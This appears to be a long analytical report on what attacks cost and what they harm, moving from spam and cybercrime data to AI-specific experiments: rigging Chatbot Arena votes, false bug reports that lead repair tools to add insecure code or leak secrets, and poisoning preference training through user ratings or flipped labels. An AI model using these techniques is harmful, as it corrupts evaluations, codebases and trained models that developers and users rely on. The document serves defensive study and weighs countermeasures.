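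Fines cannot always make a saboteur lose more than the victim. When a message fails to arrive, a blockchain has no record of whether the sender withheld it or the receiver ignored it. If the rules fine the sender $2 and the receiver $1, the receiver can sabotage the sender with a factor of 2, meaning the sender loses $2 for every $1 the receiver loses. Reversing the fines gives the sender the same power over the receiver. Whatever the fines are, one of the two has a factor of at least 1. Rating platforms have a similar problem when they have no way to identify which of two disagreeing raters is lying.

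The bound fails if attacking costs nothing, because the attacker's budget never runs down. In *The Triangle of Harm* (2019), Buterin notes that a majority can attack for free in some designs. *“Zero Cost” Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that a majority attacker can even profit. *STAKESURE* (2024) proposes destroying part of an attacker's forfeited deposit, instead of paying all of it out as insurance, to guarantee that attackers lose something.

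An attack that costs money at first may also become profitable later. Suppose that Buterin's attacker loses $1 per validator while each victim loses $3. Some victims leave, so fewer validators share a fixed pot of rewards. Under one set of assumptions in *Discouragement Attacks*, each remaining validator's reward rises by half of what each victim lost, or $1.50, which leaves the attacker 50 cents ahead per validator. Similarly, if someone flooded an open leaderboard with fake votes until honest visitors stopped voting, each later fake vote would count for more.

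### Many attackers and one prize

Attackers' total spending can grow more slowly than their number. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled contests for a single prize as lotteries in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. With n identical contestants and a prize worth V, each does best to spend V(n − 1)/n² when the others do the same.

Suppose vendors buy fake votes to compete for the top place on a leaderboard, which is worth $1,000 to the winner. Two vendors would spend $250 each ($500 in total), ten would spend $90 each ($900) and 100 would spend $9.90 each ($990). Total spending approaches the value of the prize as more vendors compete, but never exceeds it. Majumdar and Chavan's race has the same form, with the defender's testing in place of a rival's spending, so the attacker never spends more than a quarter of the prize.

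Contestants spend more if a small lead in spending makes a large difference to the result. One version of the model raises each contestant's spending to some power before comparing the amounts. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), if that power is 2 or more, the contestants' expected combined spending equals the value of the prize.

Tullock noticed that under his formula contestants can together invest more than the prize is worth, and *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) recounts that his tables include such cases. With two contestants and a power of 3, for example, the formula predicts that each will spend $750 for an even chance of winning $1,000. Each would do better by spending nothing, so rational contestants would not behave this way. The same objection applies to *Success functions in large contests* (2024), which derives overspending when the prizes are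 large and cost rises with the square of effort. Such overspending can happen only if contestants cannot stay out or fail to see that they should.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total spending also stays below the value of the prize in a broad class of contests with several rounds. In laboratory contests, however, people usually spend well above what theory predicts, and often more in total than the prize is worth.

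Even if total spending stays below the value of the prize, the losing attackers' spending harms the defender too. In the earlier leaderboard example, $2,000 of manipulation did $60,000 of harm, or $30 for every dollar. At that rate, two vendors competing for the $1,000 prize would do $15,000 of harm and ten would do $27,000, unless their fake votes partly cancelled out. The harm could never exceed $30,000, however many vendors joined in, but calculating this limit requires a known amount of harm per dollar and a single prize.

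### One method, many users

Many people can gain from the same chatbot trick because they aren't competing for a single prize. Suppose somebody spends $250 finding a universal bypass and posts it online, where 1,000 people use it. Each gains $50 and causes $5,000 of harm. The users gain $50,000 in total, and everyone else loses $5 million. The harm is still 100 times the users' gain, but it is 20,000 times the amount spent on finding the bypass.

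The person who found the bypass had no reason to count either total when deciding how hard to search. A seller would count some of the users' gains, because they affect what buyers will pay. Someone who gives the method away to impress other people may not count those gains at all, so we could infer little about the harm even from a good estimate of the finder's reward.

Guo and colleagues give two reasons to expect reuse on a large scale. Attackers can target thousands or millions of systems at once, as those behind the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked devices) did, and they can keep attacking systems that remain unpatched. Guo and colleagues report that hospital systems go unpatched for an average of 471 days. At $1,000 a day, a flaw exploited for that whole period would cost $471,000 per system. A company can close a bypass for every user at once if it runs the chatbot itself, but not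 if people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

### Measuring the ratio and lowering it

All of this is consistent with the claim that costs deter people who want money, and a high ratio makes deterrence a better investment. In the worked example, where effort costs $100 a unit, Majumdar and Chavan's condition makes deterrence worthwhile at prices up to $500 per unit of testing rate if compromise costs the defender $1,000 a day. That limit rises to $50,000 if compromise costs $100,000 a day.

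Supporters of the original claim can also reply that the ratio of victims' losses to attackers' gains is often measurable. Researchers have estimated both for crimes including spam and car theft. If a developer knew that users of a bypass gained $20,000 a year in total, and that the ratio was about 100, it could estimate the annual harm at about $2 million. A cap on attackers' total gain would then also cap the loss, at about 100 times the amount.

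The defender can often lower the ratio, too. Suppose the compromised system is an AI assistant that makes payments, and its owner limits the damage to $5,000 a day. An attacker who earns $1,000 a day may not notice the limit, and would still succeed 84% of the time if effort costs $10 a unit. But the ratio falls from 100 to 5, and the expected loss from $84,200 to $4,200. Guo and colleagues describe early defences of this kind for systems that combine AI with ordinary software, including ways to undo an action and confine the damage. A developer who trains on users' votes could similarly keep earlier versions of the reward model and restore one after discovering a batch of fake votes.

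Faster repair reduces the attacker's gain and the defender's loss in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the defender still loses less. With effort at $10 a unit and no payment limit, repairing the flaw in half a day instead of a day would reduce the expected loss from $84,200 to about $38,800, although the attacker would still succeed 78% of the time. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical cases, the attacker got in 58% of the time under both defence plans, but the plan that included faster repair reduced the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 time units.

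These methods work best when losses are frequent enough to measure and the defender can limit or reverse them. A developer can cancel a payment or discard a fake vote, but cannot take back dangerous instructions once a chatbot has given them to someone. Rare disasters also make the ratio hard to estimate. Suppose one in every thousand uses of a bypass causes $1 billion of harm and the rest cause $1,000 each. The average harm is about $1 million, but a researcher who examined 100 uses would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster and estimating the average at $1,000.

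## What ordinary cybercrime shows about attackers' profits and victims' losses

Years of research on internet crime suggest that criminals avoid methods that do not pay, much as the models predict. The research does not support another part of the claim, that victims lose roughly what attackers gain. Victims often lose more, and in the case of spam they lose about 100 times as much.

### Attackers who reuse what works

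By one count, internet criminals use only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws listed in public databases. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the cost of writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws. Their model describes mass attackers, who want to infect as many machines as possible, whoever owns them. Such an attacker pays a large sum to build an exploit and almost nothing to keep using it. Income then shrinks as owners install patches. If patches reached 90% of machines in six months, the number still open to attack would halve about every eight weeks. A new exploit is worth building only when the extra machines it reaches will bring in more than it costs.

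The model makes three predictions:

- Mass attackers will use only one vulnerability in each version of a program, because a second would mostly let them into machines they can already enter.
- They will prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit.
- They will be slow to adopt new exploits, typically waiting more than 100 days.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on data that the security company Symantec gathered from over a million computers, covering up to three years of attacks, ending in 2013. They analysed about 2.3 million records, each pairing one attack with a later one.

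The prediction that attackers would be slow to switch to new vulnerabilities was the best supported. A computer's next attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The prediction that attackers would use only one vulnerability per software version held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were mixed. Internet Explorer appeared to contradict the prediction, because attackers often used two vulnerabilities in the same version. A single pair of vulnerabilities accounted for every such case, and the exploit for one was essentially the other's code, rearranged and with new variable names. The second exploit took almost no work to write, so the exception supports the idea that development costs held attackers back.

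Evidence on easy vulnerabilities is less direct. An attacker needs fewer victims to recover the cost of a cheap exploit, and in the fullest regression, attacks that moved on to an easy vulnerability hit about 37% fewer machines. But the regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

Allodi and colleagues consider other explanations, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits, but they doubt that one because several sellers compete in underground markets. A bigger weakness is that nobody observed the attackers' income. In their model, "revenue" can even mean prestige on a hacker forum. The study therefore gives good evidence that mass attackers save effort, but it doesn't establish that they make money.

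### What 350 million messages earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured income from spam. Whether a spam campaign makes a profit depends on the cost of sending each message, the profit per sale and the chance that a message leads to a sale. Earlier researchers could estimate the cost and the profit from advertised prices but had no reliable figure for the chance of a sale. An IBM employee had claimed that one operation, Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

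Storm was a botnet whose hijacked computers received instructions through intermediary machines. Kanich and colleagues ran eight of these intermediaries and rewrote the instructions passing through, so that links in Storm's spam led to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Visitors could try to buy, but the copies did not collect their card details.

Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* (2008) quotes the results. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. Those sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign would earn about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warned against applying their figures to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone could also have moved the total by a third in either direction.

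Whether Storm made a profit depends on what it cost to send the messages. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimated retail price of just under $80 per million. At that price, the 350 million messages would have cost about $28,000, ten times what they earned. To make a profit, Storm's operators had to send a million messages for less than about $8, or less than $4 if they were working for someone else's pharmacy for the usual 40–50% commission. They may well have managed it, since they were using other people's computers. Spammers also keep going, which suggests that they make money, but the study does not prove it.

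The same figures show that the need to make a profit does little to restrain an attacker whose attempts are cheap. An advertiser who sends a million letters pays at least $250,000 and can expect about 21,500 replies. A spammer can stay in business with a response rate hundreds of thousands of times lower. By one estimate, spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day in 2008. Filters had made them send more, as Ebel and Mitra's model predicts when defences are too weak to deter attackers. Spammers can therefore stay profitable while attacking almost everyone with an email address.

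### The cost of spam to everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, compared spammers' earnings with the costs they impose on others. They used the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spam operations to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, before expenses.

Spam imposes costs on both users and email providers. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, lists the time people waste on junk messages, the genuine messages they miss because of filters, the price of filtering services, and servers with more than five times the capacity email would otherwise need. Rao and Reiley put the total at almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every $1 of spammers' revenue. At that rate, each of Storm's sales, worth about $98 on average, would have cost other people nearly $10,000.

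In Reiley and Rao's working paper (2012), the ratio of harm to gain is three times as high for spam as for car theft, and at least 100 times as high as for pollution from cars. This implies that for each dollar they gain, car thieves do about $33 of harm, while drivers do at most $1 of harm through pollution. Driving does a lot of damage in total but is also worth a lot to drivers, whereas a spam message is worth almost nothing even to its sender.

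The ratio is only approximate. In Rao and Reiley's abstract, the $20 billion is the cost to American firms and consumers, but in the passage Hern quotes, it is a worldwide total. If the abstract is right, the ratio is too low because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), however, an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference puts the spammers' benefit at about $300 million, which would reduce the ratio to about 67.

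The ratio also depends on whether losses are compared with revenue or profit. The working paper refers to $100 lost per dollar of profit, while the published version refers to $100 lost per dollar of gross revenue. If spammers kept a fifth of their revenue as profit, the published figures would mean a loss of $500 per dollar of profit.

Digitopoly also objects that money spent on filtering is income for security companies. It is, but most of the spending is still a cost to society, because the engineers and servers could have been used for something else. None of these corrections brings the ratio close to 1.

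### Stolen money and the cost of defence

Much of the $20 billion is spent on keeping spam from reaching people, so the ratio covers more than the harm from successful attacks. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates four amounts for a wide range of crimes: what criminals receive, what victims lose directly (including their time), indirect losses such as business lost because people fear fraud, and the cost of defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the study after another report put the national cost of cybercrime at £27 billion, which many experts disbelieved.

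The balance varies greatly by crime. Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, far more than governments spend on preventing it. For payment card fraud, defence costs about as much as the fraud itself, but customers and merchants forgo business worth several times more. Crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as selling fake antivirus software, earn criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen a year. Indirect losses and defence cost at least ten times that, and the largest part is cleaning up infected computers.

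Spam is again the extreme case. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on spam prevention. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, prevention alone cost more than $120 for every dollar the botnet earned.

The pattern held when some of the same researchers repeated the work in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). The newer computer crimes still cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence cost tens of dollars. Clayton (2020), who worked on both studies, summarised the 2012 result as 10 cents per person lost to cybercrime and about $100 spent on defence, roughly 1,000 times as much. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Anderson and colleagues refused to total the figures in their table in case people quoted the sum without the caveats.

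*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives a much lower ratio for cybercrime as a whole. It estimates the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly. Businesses lose another $200 billion, including about $125 billion spent on recovery, and defence accounts for the remaining $100 billion. On this breakdown, criminals take about $275 billion from victims, so the total cost is less than twice what criminals take.

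The table compares these estimates. Its last column shows the total cost to everyone else, including any stolen money, divided by the criminals' takings. For card fraud, the victims' direct losses stand in for the takings.

| Crime | Criminals' takings | Total cost to others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cybercrime (Lukosiute and colleagues) | $275 billion | $500 billion | 1.8 |
| Payment card fraud (Anderson and colleagues) | $9.2 billion | $42 billion | 4.5 |
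| Robbery in the UK, per case (Anderson and colleagues) | £109 | £4,651 | 43 |
| Spam (Rao and Reiley) | $200 million | $20 billion | 100 |

The estimates differ partly because Lukosiute and colleagues leave out indirect losses, which make up most of the card fraud figure, but mostly because they cover different types of crime. A fraudster keeps the victim's money, but a spammer gets nothing from the millions of people who delete the message. A robber gets nothing from the victim's distress, which accounts for £3,048 of the £4,651.

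Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is somewhere in between. The insurer Coalition quotes the 2019 study as suggesting that total direct losses may be 10 to 100 times the ransoms, though the data are from 2017 at the latest.

A developer who knew how much attackers were gaining therefore could not estimate the harm by applying a single ratio to every attack. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent invoices probably causes losses fairly close to what the fraudster takes. A flood of fake ratings looks more like spam, because most of the harm falls on people who are not the source of the attacker's income.

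These averages also don't measure the harm from one more attack. If the police had arrested the owners of that 2010 botnet, email providers would still have needed filters for the other two-thirds of spam. Anderson and colleagues think the world spends too much on antivirus software and firewalls and too little on catching criminals. If they are right, part of the high ratio is due to how defenders choose to respond. But defence also reduces losses, and Rao and Reiley say spam would cost much more without it.

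### Unreported crimes and unusually large losses

All these figures depend on somebody noticing the crime. Symantec could record only the attacks its software detected, and a survey can count only the losses victims know about. Official complaints miss even more. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that only 10–12% of American victims reported to it.

These studies are most likely to miss the largest losses. A thief cannot take more from a bank account than it holds, and most of the victims studied had modest amounts to lose. For business losses, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a British government survey in which the average cost of a firm's worst harmful incident was £8,260. Fewer than 80 of the firms that gave cost data had 250 or more employees, and Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the average could depend heavily on whether the sample includes one of the few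 companies with over 100,000. These averages are a poor guide to the harm that might result if someone used an AI system to help build a weapon, because they can miss the largest losses and no account balance limits that harm.

Most of the attackers in these studies also wanted money. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialist groups, some of them working for states, that pick out a few valuable targets. Anderson and colleagues observe that fraudsters try to avoid attention, because a crime that annoys people attracts the police, whereas terrorists try to be as annoying as possible. A ratio measured on fraudsters may therefore be too low for attackers who want to do damage. One such case in the 2019 study is the NotPetya worm, which a state released and which caused large losses at companies as a side effect.

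### Criminals' use of AI tools

Most of this evidence predates modern AI. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, describes how generative AI makes it cheaper for criminals to enter new markets by helping them translate their scams and impersonate people convincingly in several countries. If language barriers once made some potential victims too expensive to reach, criminals constrained by profit should now target them. More fraud of this kind would be consistent with attackers weighing their costs.

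Crime statistics are too imprecise to show how much AI has added to cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cost about $100 billion a year, but they conclude that nobody could detect such a rise directly. The FBI's complaint centre, for example, recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024. Scaling that up to the world economy gives about $70 billion if victims report 90% of losses and $630 billion if they report 10%. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations. They also expect AI to help defenders, and think its net effect could be to reduce cybercrime.

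AI could weaken the finding about mass attackers more than the finding about losses. The attackers in Symantec's data kept using old exploits because new ones were expensive, with one clear exception, a new exploit whose code they could mostly copy. If AI makes every new exploit nearly as cheap as that one, defenders can no longer expect attackers to ignore most vulnerabilities.

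## Experiments on the price of corrupting rankings and feedback

Researchers have simulated attacks that use fake leaderboard votes or dishonest ratings of chatbot answers, or run them on copies of real systems, and worked out what an attacker would have to spend. Crime statistics do not cover these attacks.

### The price of a place on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed estimate is for Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), a public leaderboard where visitors ask their own questions, vote between two models' answers, and only then learn the models' names. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers to estimate the cost of rigging its ranking in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

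Because the models' names are hidden, an attacker who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues tested 22 models and found that, with well-chosen questions, a simple classifier that only counted words could tell most models' answers from other models' with over 95% accuracy.

They then simulated an attacker on a record of 1.7 million real votes. The attacker votes for the chosen model whenever the classifier recognises it, and otherwise leaves without voting. Moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and lifting the second-ranked model to first took 696. But the fourth-ranked model needed 1,236 votes to reach third, and pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125, probably because it already had far more real votes than its neighbours.

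Voting is the smaller part of the work. The site picks models more or less at random, so the attacker has to submit about 65 questions for each chance to vote. The 696 votes therefore require about 45,000 questions, which Huang and colleagues call interactions. Their formula for the total cost is

attack cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

where the number of accounts is the number of actions divided by the number the site allows per account, rounded up.

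On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the classifier accounts for nearly all of the cost. Huang and colleagues estimate that it costs $440 or less, based on 200 questions at about $2.20 each to collect 50 sample answers from each of 30 models. Chatbot Arena was never this exposed, because it has always had some protection against bots and discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name.

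### Raising the price to $99,000

Limiting the number of actions per account increases the first term of the formula. Suppose an account costs $1 and allows 100 actions (both figures are invented). The attacker then needs 450 accounts, which cost $450. Cutting the limit to ten actions raises the cost to $4,500, but it also turns away honest visitors who have more than ten questions.

Huang and colleagues also suggest rejecting questions that have already been used. The attacker would then need a new question and a new classifier trained for it each time. At $2.20 per interaction, moving the second-ranked model to first place would cost about $99,000, or 225 times as much as on an undefended site. The table applies the same price to other results from their simulations.

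| Move | Votes | Interactions | Cost at $2.20 per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | $39,600 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,200 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 | $22,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 | $187,000 |

These costs depend on the site enforcing the rule for every question. If it checked only the questions that came with a vote, the attacker would need 696 new questions instead of 45,000, and the cost would fall to about $1,500. The $2.20 per question is only the price of buying sample answers from other companies' models, so a 90% drop in that price would cut the total from $99,000 to $9,900.

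A more serious problem is that a model's developer hardly needs the classifier. Huang and colleagues point out that developers can keep a record of what their own models write, or mark the text in ways only they can detect. The defence is therefore least effective against developers, who probably have the most to gain from a higher rank.

### No known attempts

In a note in the paper, Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. This would be consistent with the cost having deterred everyone, but also with attackers having succeeded unnoticed, which is quite possible. Huang and colleagues designed a test for suspicious voters, but an attacker could easily pass it by following the public ranking when voting on models other than the target. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking exposed this attacker but gave honest readers a less accurate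 leaderboard.

Even if nobody has tried this, the price of votes may not be the reason. A developer caught cheating could lose its customers' trust, and that risk may deter developers more than the cost of accounts and questions. Developers may also have easier ways to climb the rankings. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recount a complaint by Shivalika Singh and colleagues that testing models on the site before release gave some developers access to more data than others. How much this matters is disputed.

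A fall in suspicious votes after the site made each action more expensive would be better evidence of deterrence. The operators' note does not compare suspicious votes before and after such a change.

### What a higher rank is worth

Whether $99,000 would deter an attacker depends on what first place is worth. Fleisig and colleagues write that rankings influence which models people use, companies' publicity, investors' decisions and ultimately revenue, but they do not estimate these effects in dollars. For a developer that makes $100 million a year from its models after running costs, first place would pay for the attack if it raised that income by 0.1% for a year. The $99,000 cost would be very unlikely to stop such a company if it had no fear of getting caught.

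Gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket have bet on which company would lead Chatbot Arena on a given date. According to Struct, a site that tracks these bets, 1,302 traders generated $514,000 of trading on whether xAI would be in first place at the end of November 2025. A gambler who rigged the ranking could win only what others had staked, which is less than the trading volume because the same bet can change hands many times. The volume may also be inflated by "wash trading", in which traders deal with themselves to make a market look busy. Fortune (2025) reported estimates by Columbia University researchers of wash trading on Polymarket.

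Rigging the ranking to win such a bet could easily be profitable if it cost $440. If it cost $99,000, the gambler would have to win almost a fifth of the market's trading volume to break even. The defence could therefore deter gamblers, whose possible winnings are limited, but might not deter a large developer.

### Manipulation with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how leaderboards turn votes into rankings. Most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. A model with score a should win a fraction eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) of its matches against a model with score b. These leaderboards fit the scores to all the votes together, so a model's rank can change because of matches it did not play.

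Using just over 100,000 public votes on 55 models from LMArena, Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation:

- **Strategic voting** means voting for whichever answer helps the chosen model, even when it is not in the match. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, had already studied such votes. With up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about a tenth of the total, the most effective method raised a model by as many as 20 places. A method that needed far less computation managed 15.
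- **Strategic nomination** means entering extra models that tend to lose to the chosen model but beat its rivals. Ten copies of one well-chosen model raised another from 19th to 4th, though most models gained between one and seven places.
- **Strategic prompting** means asking questions that suit the chosen model and then voting honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th on the strength of questions in Hungarian.

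Combining nomination with prompting raised one model by 45 places on a board of 55. That was the largest rise, and only nine models rose by more than ten places. Fleisig and colleagues did not add strategic voting to this combination.

Strategic prompting is hard to deter by raising the attacker's costs. The attacker does not have to recognise any model, so the $2.20 for the classifier drops out of the cost formula. Banning repeated questions would only force the attacker to think of new ones. Individual votes do not look suspicious either, because each is the voter's real opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language has little effect.

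They also tried a new scoring rule against nomination. It cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

All these results come from recorded votes because the researchers chose not to interfere with a live ranking. Their main results for strategic voting also assume that the attacker knows which models are in each match. In a separate test, they identified most downloadable models with over 80% precision, but three OpenAI models with only about 40–50%, where guessing would have given 25%.

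### More votes, more work

The number of votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its size. Fleisig and colleagues varied their data from a quarter to twice the original number of votes, and found that manipulating the same share of votes produced roughly the same rise in rank. They reused existing votes to get beyond the original size, so they did not test a larger set of real ones. In their data, a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, and 2% of that is over 100,000.

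This gives a simple formula for the attacker's bill:

cost = share of votes needed × total votes × price per vote

If a fake vote costs 10 cents (an invented price), the same rise costs $200 on the small board and $10,000 on the large one. Attackers who would gain less than the attack costs should stay away, so popularity offers some protection. This protection is weak compared with encryption, where one more binary digit in a key can double the attacker's work. To double the cost of an attack on a leaderboard, the site has to attract twice as many honest votes or make each fake vote twice as expensive.

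A high rank is presumably worth more on a popular leaderboard. If a place on the large board is worth fifty times as much as the same place on the small one, the attack is just as profitable. Growth deters attackers only if the number of votes rises faster than the value of a high rank.

The total number of votes can also be misleading, because a model's score depends mostly on its own matches. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the 696 votes that lifted a model to first place were 0.04% of all the votes on the site but 3.5% of the roughly 20,000 votes on matches involving that model. When Fleisig and colleagues enlarged their data, every model's record grew, but a newly listed model starts with few votes however large the board is. It should therefore take fairly few votes to promote a new model, at the time when publicity is most useful to its developer.

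A fixed number of fake votes has less effect as honest votes accumulate. A developer who wanted to stay in first place all year would have to keep buying more, while a gambler would need the lead only on the day the bet was settled.

### False bug reports at $0.0003 each

A fake vote costs a leaderboard very little to process, but for some AI systems, handling a message costs far more than an attacker spends to send it. In automated program repair, for example, an AI tool reads a bug report, writes a fix and submits it for approval. The tool uses a report's plausibility as a proxy for whether the bug is real.

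Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, used a language model to write 51 false bug reports about copies of five well-known open-source projects, and gave them to a tool that writes patches in response to such reports. Thirteen were meant to waste the defenders' time and computing budget, and the others were meant to make the tool add insecure code, leak secrets or undo an earlier security fix. The tool produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

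Each report cost about $0.0003 to write, while running the repair tool on it cost an average of $0.87. The best filter cost a little under $0.003 per report, about nine times as much as writing one. It caught 47% of them and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports. Filtering followed by an AI review of the finished patches caught 35 of the 51, or 69%, but a person still had to read and act on the AI's comments.

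At these prices, a saboteur who only wants to raise the defender's costs could spend one dollar on about 3,400 reports, which would cost almost $3,000 to process. That is a griefing factor of nearly 3,000. The filter caught only 2 of the 13 time-wasting reports, so using it would lower the factor only to about 2,500.

But the $0.0003 covers only the text. The attacker also needs accounts to post from, and a project would soon block an account that sent 3,400 reports. If an account cost $1 and lasted for ten reports, each report would cost about 10 cents and the factor would fall to about 9. The defender can also cap the loss by setting a daily budget for the tool or running it only on reports from known contributors.

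An attacker who wants to plant a security flaw must also get the project to accept the patch. Two experts who reviewed the false reports found them plausible at first glance but thought close human review would stop most of them. The 90% success rate therefore applies only to fooling the tool, and the whole attack would succeed less often wherever people check the tool's work.

### Ratings from ordinary users

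Developers may train later versions of a chatbot on its users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one ordinary user could exploit this to teach a model something false. The attacker in the experiments can only ask questions that sometimes draw out a false answer, and then rate that answer as good. They cannot write training examples directly.

The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a "wag". The model chose the false answer in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the questions. In a similar test with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

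The effect was usually much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It did write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, but with 200 poisoned examples it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They call the results comparable, but they report far lower rates, 11% on multiple-choice tests and 5% on open-ended ones.

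*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap in models trained with DPO, where 10% of the answer pairs were poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new questions.

Hillel and colleagues used two small models that anyone can download, and a commercial developer may screen its users' ratings before training on them. However, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), Rando and Tramèr found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoned feedback.

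None of these experiments includes a price for the attack, but it can be roughly estimated. If each of the 200 ratings took a minute, all of them would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost about $67 at $20 an hour. An attacker who could not see how the developer selected its data might have to submit many more ratings.

### Paid annotators who lie

Developers also pay people to compare answers. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied an annotator who cannot change the answers but can lie about which is better. They started from an existing attack that reverses 5% of the labels to make a chatbot write longer answers, a harmless goal that is easy to measure. Their largest dataset had 160,800 comparisons, so the attack reversed about 8,000 labels. Three models trained on the altered data wrote answers 55% to 163% longer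 on average.

Kusaka and colleagues then asked how few false labels would have the same effect. In the simplest version of their analysis, a reward model scores an answer by adding up n weighted features. The labels affect training only through n totals, one for each feature. When there are many more labels than features, many different sets of false labels produce the same totals, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. On the largest dataset, this method removed 20–30% of the false labels and kept between half and four-fifths of the extra length. On a dataset about half that size, it removed 8–13% and kept at least nine-tenths. In simulations, the method began to reduce the number of false labels needed once there were roughly five times as many labels as features.

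An annotator may not need to spend any money on such an attack, because the developer pays for false labels as well as true ones. The annotator's main risk is losing the job. A profit constraint that counted only the attacker's spending would not limit this attack, so the developer has to rely on catching liars, for example by giving the same comparison to several people.

### When honest data raises the price

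On a leaderboard, the number of fake votes needed grows with the number of real ones. For feedback, however, Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The effect was already statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples, and the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when honest examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues cite a similar result by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can affect models of very different sizes.

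Theoretical work seems to suggest the opposite. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result as showing that this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

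Yang and colleagues' own analysis suggests how both findings could be right. They consider an attacker who reverses existing labels in data used for DPO, and prove for a simplified class of models that

number of reversed labels ≥ g ÷ 2β

Here g measures how strongly the honest data would pull a model away from the behaviour the attacker wants, and β is a training setting. Each reversed label can cancel at most 2β of that pull. If g is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 500 labels and may need to reverse more. Yang and colleagues also show how to identify cases in which no attack within a given budget can succeed.

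Honest data adds to g only if it contradicts what the attacker wants. Each honest vote on a model's leaderboard matches helps determine its score, so more votes make the score harder to manipulate. Ratings of answers about cooking, however, don't contradict a lie about an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that their result arises because honest feedback on other subjects does little to cancel the poisoned examples.

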